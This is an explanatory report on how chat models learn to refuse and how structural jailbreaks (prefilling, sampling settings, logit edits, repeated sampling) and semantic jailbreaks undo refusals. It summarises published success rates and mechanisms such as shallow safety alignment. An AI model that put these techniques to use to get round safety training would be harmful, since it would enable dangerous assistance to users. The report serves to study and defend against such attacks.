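# Structural and semantic jailbreaks, and what each shows about how language models learn to refuse

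## How do chat models learn to refuse, and what separates structural from semantic jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to help with a request that its developers trained it to refuse as harmful, such as a request for malware or a poison recipe. Jailbreaks are broadly either structural or semantic. A structural jailbreak interferes with how the model generates its answer, for instance by fixing the answer's first words, without changing the request. A semantic jailbreak changes only the request's wording, its framing or the reasons it gives.

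Both kinds of jailbreak work on models that almost always refuse the plain request, so it is unclear what those models learned when they were trained to refuse. They may have learned something like a concern about harm, or only a habit of producing certain sentences after certain questions. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a model generates text and how developers train it.

### How a model writes an answer

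A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose only two tokens can start an answer, one that begins a refusal, with a logit of 4, and one that begins a helpful reply, with a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, the refusing token has a probability of about 88%. At a temperature of 2, it drops to about 73%, though the model itself hasn't changed. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

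A chat model can't delete a token once it has written it. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, and the model processes it in much the same way as the words the user typed.

Language models hold conversations using a chat template, which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The template turns the whole exchange into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show which parts belong to the system instructions, the user and the assistant. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end-of-turn marker. The boundary between question and answer is therefore just a few tokens, and anyone who controls the sequence can add text after it. The simplest structural jailbreak, prefilling, does this by writing the start of the assistant's turn and letting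 the model continue from it.

### Where refusals come from

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. Its training objective doesn't specifically teach it to refuse requests.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect pairs of requests and good responses, put them in the chat template, and train the model to predict the responses token by token. The loss function is the same as in the first stage, except that it excludes the user's words. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals.

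Those refusals can be very uniform. *Safe Transformer* (2026), which describes a research set-up where one internal switch controls whether the model helps or declines, paired each of 9,000 prompts with a refusal drawn at random from a short list of stock sentences, all variations on "I cannot help with that." *Safety Tax* (2025) contrasts a uniform set of refusals with a more varied one, both for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning in the first set is always the same remark that the question should not be answered, while in the second it is long and differs with the request. Both kinds of data train the model one token at a time, and with stock sentences a model could satisfy the training signal by learning which questions to follow with a few words of apology.

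The third stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference in score predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the model close to where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. If the raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals become more likely. The result is an aligned model, one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

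According to Lambert, fine-tuning adjusts the model per token and shows it one response to copy, while RLHF works on the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid. A good deal of evidence still points to shallow safety alignment, in which safety training changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, even though preference training might be expected to teach something deeper than an opening phrase.

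Training recipes have grown longer since around the launch of ChatGPT, when the standard one used roughly 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 comparisons, followed by one round of RLHF. By 2026 developers ran many rounds, added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and often trained several specialist models before merging their skills into one. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. Claims about how a leading commercial model learned to refuse are therefore partly inferred from smaller, open models.

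### What the attacker changes, and what access it takes

A structural jailbreak requires control over the generation process. The attacker may prefill the answer, change the sampling settings, or alter the logits before sampling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can do all of this. They can also turn off any filter placed around the model, as *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) points out, which leaves the trained refusal as the main remaining safeguard.

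Providers of closed models decide how much of the process to expose, and they have been exposing less. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers for getting answers in a fixed format. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* now lists prefilling and sampling parameters among the settings that return an error. OpenAI's reasoning models also generally accept no sampling parameters, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that users compiled on the company's forum. These restrictions limit who can carry out structural attacks and on which models, but they don't make the attacks less informative about refusal.

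A semantic jailbreak requires only typing messages to the model, and it can take many forms. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack an Italian chat model and used the resulting 1,364 conversations to refine a taxonomy of seven families. One family is role play and fiction. Others include persuasion, claiming special privileges, encoding the request, and hiding it among distractions.

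*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines semantic jailbreaks more narrowly, as prompts in fluent, ordinary language that contain no short string whose removal would stop the attack from working, because the harmful content is the meaning of the prompt. This definition captures the typical case well but leaves out ciphers and odd spellings. The broader definition includes them because they also change how the attacker writes the request and leave the generation process untouched.

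Other researchers have drawn the same distinction for practical reasons. *JailMeter* (2026) left two attacks out of its dataset of jailbreak prompts as unsuitable. One varies the sampling settings and the other forces particular tokens into the answer, neither of which can be recorded in a list of prompts. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which builds a taxonomy of attacks and audits how well benchmarks cover them, puts "decoding and generation manipulation" in a separate class and acknowledges that several attacks in it need access to the model's internals. A safety benchmark that consists of prompts will therefore tend to miss structural attacks altogether.

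Two well-known attacks are hard to classify as structural or semantic. The first is an optimised suffix, a string, usually gibberish, that a program attaches to an otherwise unchanged request. The program repeatedly revises the string using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would change the output. In the original version of the method, it searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The suffix enters through the prompt, as a semantic attack does, but it targets the first words of the answer, as prefilling does, and it carries no argument or disguise. Pratap and colleagues cite measurements in which nearly 90% of such strings scored above 1,000 on perplexity, a gauge of how improbable a text looks to a language model, and others in which random edits to a tenth of the characters cut the attack's success below 1%. Edits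 that small seldom destroy a text's meaning, so an optimised suffix is better understood as a structural attack that enters through the prompt.

In the other case, many-shot prompting, the attacker fills a single prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. The attacker again needs only a text box and leaves the request itself unchanged. Like prefilling, the attack relies on autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. But in many-shot prompting, the misleading text is in the user's turn and only imitates the assistant's.

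Some papers label jailbreaks as structural even though they change only the request, which makes them semantic in this report's terms. *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses "structure transformations" for harmful requests recast as database queries or data formats. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that screen prompts, lists "structural obfuscation" among its ways of disguising a request.

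### Counting successes

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge scores the answers, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of judge.

The oldest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to check the answer against a list of stock refusal phrases. If the answer contains or begins with one, the attack counts as a failure; otherwise it counts as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of this method misclassifying a refusal. Asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, a model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children. The warning contained no listed phrase, so the attack counted as a success. The opposite error is also possible. The list in *SafeSteer* (2026) includes the word "illegal",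 so an answer could mention that something is illegal, give every detail asked for, and still count as a refusal.

The usual replacement is a second language model that reads the request and the answer and judges whether the attack succeeded. This judge also makes mistakes. In another of Davis and colleagues' examples, a model was asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices and replied with advice on investigating a hacked wallet, which the judge counted as a success. When they ran one suffix attack with three different judge models, the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. Part of that spread may come from the attack itself, since each judge also took part in its own separate run, but with a range this wide, a single reported success rate is weak evidence on its own.

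In their remedy, one model sees only the answer and writes down the request that its content would satisfy, ignoring anything the answer only repeats or declines to give. A second query produces five decoys, which are requests similar to the original that ask for something different. A new query then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy in turn and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The attack counts as successful only if the reconstructed request is picked in at least three of the five comparisons.

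This procedure had an average error of 0.147, on a scale from 0 to 1, against human labels on the answers in one benchmark, StrongREJECT, compared with 0.556 for phrase matching. It hardly ever mistakes a refusal for a success, but it undercounts successes, with an average error above 0.4 on answers that do fulfil the request. Davis and colleagues accept this undercounting because they consider published rates too high already. They tested only small judges, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and judge size may matter a lot. The rubric that comes with StrongREJECT did badly in their tests, yet Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found that it agreed with human labels 89.5% of the time. Mu used different data and a 27-billion-parameter judge modified so that it would not refuse to read harmful text.

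The error also depends on the kind of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. Of the 50 selected answers they examined from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that gibberish suffixes may cause a similar problem by provoking confused answers that judges mistakenly count as successes.

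The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. For these reasons, a structural attack with a 90% success rate in one paper cannot be ranked against a semantic attack with a 60% rate in another. Experiments that hold the judge and the number of tries fixed and change one thing about the attack or the training are much more useful for comparison.

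### Two hypotheses about refusal

On the first hypothesis, refusal is an output pattern. Training has taught the model to begin its answer in a certain way when a request looks a certain way, and little else. Refusal should then fail whenever something displaces the pattern. If the answer starts with other words, the model should continue helpfully, because it never learned what to do after such an opening. If the request is phrased unlike anything in the safety data, the refusal should not start.

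The second view is that refusal expresses a value, meaning only a stable disposition to withhold harmful help because of what the help would do. A model with this disposition should still refuse when a request is reworded, as long as the harm remains recognisable. It should also stop if it has started to comply, since three sentences into dangerous instructions it has, if anything, better evidence of harm than it had at the start.

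Structural attacks test the value hypothesis more cleanly because they leave the request unchanged, so the model loses no information about what the user wants. Semantic attacks are harder to interpret. A person with excellent values might help after hearing a false story about a hospital emergency because they were not sceptical enough. A cipher might hide the harm from a model that would have refused if it had understood the request. Semantic attacks count most heavily against the value hypothesis when the model clearly understands the request and helps anyway.

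Neither hypothesis has to be true of every model, or wholly true of any. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. It gave no harmful answers when they tried each request once. When they tried each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, judged by the StrongREJECT criteria. They suggest "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", which sounds like the first hypothesis. But a model with a real aversion to harm would also sometimes produce a bad token, because its tokens are sampled at random. What the model writes after that token should show which hypothesis fits better.

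## Why does supplying the first words of an answer undo a refusal?

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is a product. It is the probability of the answer's opening, given the request, multiplied by the probability of the rest, given the request and that opening. If $x$ is the request, $o$ the opening of a harmful answer and $r$ the rest of it, then

$$P(o, r \mid x) = P(o \mid x) \times P(r \mid x, o)$$

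The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening, even if the opening is a single token. Suppose an aligned model has a probability of 0.001 of starting its answer with a certain harmful opening, and a probability of 0.9 of continuing harmfully after it. The whole harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. Prefilling fixes the opening, so the first factor drops out and the probability becomes 0.9. The attacker has skipped the step at which the model was likely to refuse, without changing the model's weights or the user's request.

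Safety training can lower the chance of a harmful answer by making a model less likely to start one or less likely to continue one it has started. Suppose two models are equally unlikely to start a harmful answer, but the first continues 90% of those it starts and the second only 1%. Sending each model 100 harmful requests would most likely produce no harmful answers from either. With the opening supplied, the first would comply with about 90 of the requests and the second with about one. Prefilling is therefore useful for measurement as well as attack, because it isolates how likely a model is to continue, which ordinary testing rarely reaches.

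### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They contrast it with deep alignment, which lets a model recover from a harmful start to its answer. Their main experiments used the base and aligned versions of two small open models that are now old, Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024).

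The aligned versions nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues then made the base models begin their answers with a refusal. Without this prefill, the base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When its answer had to start with an apology followed by "but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the base Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Other refusal openings had a smaller effect, but even the weakest of the five lowered the base Llama's rate to 16.4%.

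Base models probably continue a refusal once it has begun because their training text contains many refusals, and people who write that they can't do something seldom go on to do it. A model can therefore produce a complete and harmless refusal even if safety training has taught it only how to start one.

This result shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token. They obtained a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$ in an answer $y$, they gave both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and computed the KL divergence between the models' predictions for the next token:

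$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \ln \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. If the aligned model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.999 at the first position and the base model gives it 0.3, the divergence is about 1.2. If these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.1 further into the harmful answer, the divergence there is about 0.01.

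For both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model's predictions differed from those of a model with no safety training much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. After those first tokens, the two models predicted much the same next words.

The KL measurement has two weaknesses when taken alone. It reflects every change that training made, including changes of tone and format that have nothing to do with safety. The divergence might also shrink because a longer text does more to determine what comes next, so any two competent models should agree more. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the differences between aligned and base models faded as the text grew longer. Some of the drop that Qi and colleagues found may therefore be due to text length.

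In a more direct prefilling experiment, they supplied the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answers and let the aligned models continue. As $k$ grew, the share of harmful results rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

A fine-tuning experiment also supports this explanation. Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After six update steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most over the first few tokens. Six steps may have been enough because the original safety training had changed little beyond those tokens.

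### Prefilling on current open models

A result about two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024 might not hold for newer or larger models. The broadest test of this is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, which Lukas Struppek, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine of the research non-profit FAR.AI published in February 2026. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, including versions of Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their main dataset, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

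Each request had 23 kinds of prepared opening, with five versions of each. A freely available model that no longer refused requests wrote most of the openings, so the attack needed little skill or computing power.

Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no opening, to separate the effect of the 115 openings from the effect of trying 115 times. They counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the answer as strong, actionable help. Neither judge saw the supplied opening, so a harmful-sounding opening couldn't make an attack count as successful by itself.

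When an attacker could try every opening, the attack success rate approached 100% on nearly all the models. Among the six large recent models that Struppek and colleagues examined most closely, the lowest rate was 75%, for the reasoning model Qwen3-Next Thinking. An attacker limited to the single best kind of opening, with five tries per request, still succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on over 90% with four of the other five.

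With the same number of tries but no opening supplied, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so most of its apparent weakness to prefilling was a general weakness to harmful requests. Other models refused much more often without an opening, which left more refusals for prefilling to undo. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, with the aligned version made to skip its reasoning stage. The five-try columns compare the best-performing kind of opening with the best-performing of 23 sets of five plain tries.

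| Qwen3 8B | No opening, five tries | Best kind of opening, five tries | No opening, 115 tries | All openings, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5% | 93.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Aligned model | 7.3% | 88.8% | 17.3% | 95.5% |

Over five tries without an opening, the aligned model is 35 percentage points safer than the base model, but with the most effective kind of opening, the gap shrinks to less than five points. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in token probabilities, and here it appears in the finished answers of a newer model.

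A supplied opening also more than doubles the base model's five-try rate, although that model has had no training to refuse. Base models often don't answer questions, and an opening makes an answer a more likely continuation. A similar effect may account for part of the aligned model's rise from 7.3% to 88.8%, so that rise may overstate how much prefilling undoes refusals.

Within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones, and in one group of Qwen reasoning models the larger ones were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues infer that vulnerability depends more on training data and alignment than on the number of parameters. If so, making models larger won't fix the problem unless their safety training also changes.

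In at least one model, Qwen3-Next Instruct, prefilling removes refusals without making the model less competent. Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefilling works by confusing the model, which should also make it worse at other tasks. They supplied openings in the same styles for mathematics problems, about 97% of which the model solves unaided. Most kinds of opening reduced its accuracy little or not at all. The exceptions were mainly openings that garbled the text, and those were also poor attacks.

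The study's requests are mostly for general information and need little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The judges also made some mistakes in both directions. These errors could shift the figure for a particular model, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Qwen3 8B's.

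### Do only the first few tokens matter?

Struppek and colleagues found that openings that simply agree to help, without mentioning the subject of the request, usually fail. The shallow account, taken literally, predicts that any agreeable opening should work, because a few words of consent take the place of the refusal and the aligned model should then behave like a base model. Averaged over the six large models, the openings that simply agreed succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, even with five tries each. Agreement that named the subject succeeded on 47.1%, and the best of the 23 kinds of opening succeeded on 73.7%.

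The two kinds of agreement differ by only a few words and displace the stock refusal equally well, yet one works more than twice as often. So what an opening says matters as well as its position.

One explanation is that bare agreement puts little constraint on what the model writes next. After a general offer of help, an answer can still turn to safety advice or offer help with something else without contradicting itself. This is harder after an opening that names the subject. The second factor in the formula therefore depends on how strongly the opening points towards a harmful continuation, and isn't a fixed property of the model. Another possible explanation is that newer models have learned to refuse somewhat later than the first few words. The averages can't separate these explanations, but on either one the literal account is too simple for current models.

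Struppek and colleagues also found some sign of restraint in answers that counted as successful attacks. They compared prefilled answers with answers from versions of the same models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged which answer in each pair was clearer, more complete and deeper. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, it chose the edited model's answer in 85.8% of pairs, so something in the unedited model apparently still limited the answer after the prefilled opening. The result reversed for the larger GPT-OSS model, where GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of pairs, perhaps because the editing had damaged the model's general ability.

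Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They trained a GPT model to be deliberately harmful and had it write answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the beginnings of those answers, from tens to thousands of tokens long, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. A 25-token opening cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including GPT-OSS. Refusal took a longer opening to suppress in Claude Sonnet 4, but its rate fell below 25% once the opening reached 100 tokens.

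These openings came from real harmful answers, so they were already on topic. That may be why 25 tokens had a much larger effect than bare agreement. The two studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues relied on phrase matching and checked at most 50 tokens, so they may have missed some refusals.

The value hypothesis predicts more refusal as a harmful answer goes on, but these models refused less. They might have stopped recognising the harm as the text grew, or recognised it and continued anyway. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues paused the answer partway through, inserted the chat template's marker for the start of an assistant turn, and let the model write up to 20 more tokens.

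The method restored refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of harmful text, and most of the well-aligned open models did so at every length tested. Zhang and colleagues report few refusals when they used the method on harmless tasks, so whether the marker triggers an apology depends on the text before it.

They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations at the inserted marker, and it distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. In the model they examined at several depths, an open Llama, the two kinds became easier to separate further into the answer. The returning refusals are stronger evidence, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses.

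This makes it unlikely that the models learned only a few stock phrases. They can tell that a text is harmful hundreds of tokens in, and they refuse if they can start a new turn. But this recognition seems to affect what they write mainly at the start of a turn, whereas a person who noticed halfway through a set of instructions that they were dangerous could stop without being told to begin again.

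A language model doesn't have to decide whether to refuse in its first few words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer, and repeats the KL measurement on that model. The difference between the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart was spread across the assessment, peaked around the token that gives the decision, and then gradually vanished. The paper concludes that this design removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates.

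That may be too hopeful, because if the two models converge after the decision, the aligned one has little to stop a harmful answer once the decision has gone the wrong way. An attacker who could write both the assessment and the decision might find the same weakness later in the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives a reason to expect this, since it attributes shallowness to autoregressive consistency and argues that the resulting weaknesses extend beyond the opening words.

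### Closing the route

Anthropic closed this route for its newer models early in 2026. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for 5 February announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not support prefilling. In 2025, Anthropic had offered prefilling except when Claude reasoned at length before answering. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, no model from Claude 4.6 onwards supports it, while earlier models still do. Developers can still place assistant messages earlier in a conversation, but the model begins each new answer itself.

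Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough that prefilling is no longer needed for most of its former uses. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as one of these uses and now recommends clear prompting instead. Developers with legitimate purposes had evidently been relying on the same effect as attackers.

OpenAI has been more open about the safety problem. Kien Do (2026), a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told developers on OpenAI's forum that the company had no plans to offer prefilling because "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

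Rejecting prefilled requests is a sensible precaution and fully prevents prefilling, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the worked example, the attacker's chance of success falls back to 0.0009 per attempt, but the model's probability of continuing from a harmful opening is still 0.9. Anything else that makes such an opening more likely leads to the same continuation. An optimised suffix in the prompt can do this. So can repeated attempts, since 1,000 independent attempts at 0.0009 each have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

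Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to recover better from a harmful start, but the withdrawal is not evidence for or against this. Zhang and colleagues ran their test on Claude Sonnet 4, and the withdrawal prevents outside researchers from repeating it on newer Claude models through the public interface.

Developers of open-weight models can't stop users from prefilling answers, because users control the software, and Do notes that the common programs for running such models accept prefilled answers by default. Protection has to come from training that also makes the second factor small, which recovery training aims to do.

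## What do sampling settings and altered token probabilities show about refusal?

Prefilling makes a harmful opening certain. Other structural attacks let the model write every word but change how the software picks words from the model's probabilities, or how many answers it samples. These attacks show how much probability the model gives to answers other than its usual refusal.

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick a token, takes the most probable one at every step. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and raising the temperature narrows the gaps between them.

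Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Suppose an answer begins with a refusing token 95% of the time and with a certain helpful token 1% of the time. Top-p sampling with $p$ at 0.9 keeps only the refusing token, so the model always starts with a refusal. Top-k sampling with $k$ at 10 could keep the helpful token too, and would then draw it about 1% of the time. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time, whether the helpful token had a probability of 1% or one in a billion.

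### What repeated tries add

The earlier examples of repeated attempts all follow one formula. An answer with probability $p$ per try turns up at least once in $n$ independent tries with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that refuses a request 99% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of answering it at least once in 100 tries. The formula holds for a single request but can mislead if $p$ is an average over many. Suppose a model answers 1% of attempts across 100 harmful requests. If every request has a 1% chance of being answered, 100 tries at each will get answers to about 63 of them, but if the model always answers one request and never answers the rest, the same number of tries will get an answer to only one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this in jailbreak data on 159 harmful prompts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.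 With more tries, the chance that all of them failed shrank exponentially for each prompt but much more slowly for the average, because some prompts had a very small chance of success per try.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of plain repetition in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to five open models. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

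| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on the greedy test, and Phi-4 only slightly safer, but they differ greatly over 10,000 tries.

Sampling more answers to each request also gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests if each had 10,000 harmless answers. The judge here probably did better, since it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers for 82% of the requests, but it may have made more mistakes on other models. In the Llama 2 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the automated judge found a harmful answer to 50% of the requests, while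 a rough check by hand found one for about 42%.

Some of the apparent effect of sampling settings comes from repeated tries. A 2023 study reported an 89% success rate from varying the settings, compared with 31% for an optimised suffix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that the first figure came from the best of 392 answers per request and the second from a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

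In the paper's rerun of the experiment on Llama 2, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under every setting except the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when there are many tries.

### Searching for a harmful answer

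Sampling is a slow way to find rare answers. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) propose searching for them instead. Their jailbreak oracle problem is to determine, for a given model, request, sampling method and judge, whether any harmful answer has a probability above a threshold.

A fixed threshold wouldn't work, because the probability of an exact text falls with nearly every token added. Lin and colleagues therefore set the threshold for an answer of $n$ tokens relative to ordinary answers:

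$$\tau(n) = \epsilon \times L_n$$

They estimated $L_n$, the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of a sampled answer, from harmless requests, and usually set $\epsilon$ to one in 10,000. They describe this as covering jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 answers, but that is imprecise because the threshold applies to one exact wording. The chance of getting some harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful wordings.

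With ten candidate tokens per step, there are $10^{20}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, far too many to check. Their program, Boa, first samples ten answers normally. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible continuations, starting with the branches a judge model rates most promising. For the first 20 tokens, it tries the permitted candidates evenly, because the most likely ones tend to lead to refusals.

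Lin and colleagues gave Boa ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found a harmful answer to 24.22% of the requests with the model's default top-p setting and to over 90% with top-k sampling, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20. They explain the gap much as in the example above: top-p sampling often removes everything except the refusal, while top-k sampling always leaves alternatives.

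Boa looks for answers that are possible, however rare, so the top-k figure doesn't mean that the model would comply with 90% of requests in ordinary use. The top-p figure is a minimum, because Boa ran out of time on 69.53% of the requests. It finished the search and found nothing on about 6%. The comparison therefore shows that harmful answers are much easier to find under top-k sampling, but not that top-p sampling rules them out. Both figures may be too high, because Lin and colleagues chose the judge model that reported the most jailbreaks, and that model may be lenient.

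They also used Boa to recheck prompts from existing attacks, which researchers usually test with greedy decoding. Optimised suffixes succeeded against Llama 3.1 on 25.00% of requests with greedy decoding and 39.06% with Boa. For automatically reworded prompts against Qwen 3, the figures were 13.28% and 46.88%. Many attacks that seemed to fail under greedy decoding had made a harmful answer reachable without making it the greedy output, so greedy decoding alone can't be used to distinguish them from attacks that had no effect.

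Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. Boa found no harmful answers from this model under the default setting, and found them for only 2.34% of requests under top-k sampling. Training can therefore largely remove the weakness to top-k sampling.

### Changing the scores

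Temperature never changes which token is most likely, but an attacker can change this by editing the logits. In the earlier example with logits of 4 and 2, subtracting 5 from the refusing token's logit cuts its probability from about 88% to about 5%. The model computes the same scores as before, but the software changes them before choosing a token. The software can do this at every token, so unlike prefilling, it can also block a refusal that would begin later in the answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* that the attacker needs access to the output scores but not to the model's gradients.

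An early measurement on Llama 2 helps explain why such edits work. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the aligned model with a copy they had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. The two models differed most over the first tokens, in line with the KL measurements by Qi and colleagues. They also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap grew as the answer went on. The aligned model therefore ranked many of the unsafe model's preferred words highly, and a modest change in the scores could put them first. Some of this overlap only reflects shared grammar, since any two fluent models will agree on many common words.

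### Withholding help without refusing

If an attacker blocks the usual words of refusal, a model could still withhold help by writing about something else. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this. They had GPT-4o turn each of 100 harmful instructions into a harmless question on the same topic. For example, a request for ways to steal from a museum became a question about how museums protect their collections. They combined each instruction with 34 agreeable openings to make 3,400 training examples. Each example contained a safe answer to the harmless question and a harmful answer to the original request, both starting with the same opening.

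The shared opening matters because of how preference training works. The training rewards a larger gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If $o$ is the opening, $r^+$ the rest of the safe answer and $r^-$ the rest of the harmful one, the probability of the opening cancels out:

$$\log P(o, r^+ \mid x) - \log P(o, r^- \mid x) = \log P(r^+ \mid x, o) - \log P(r^- \mid x, o)$$

The model therefore learns from the preference only what to write after it has apparently agreed, which ordinary safety training seems to neglect.

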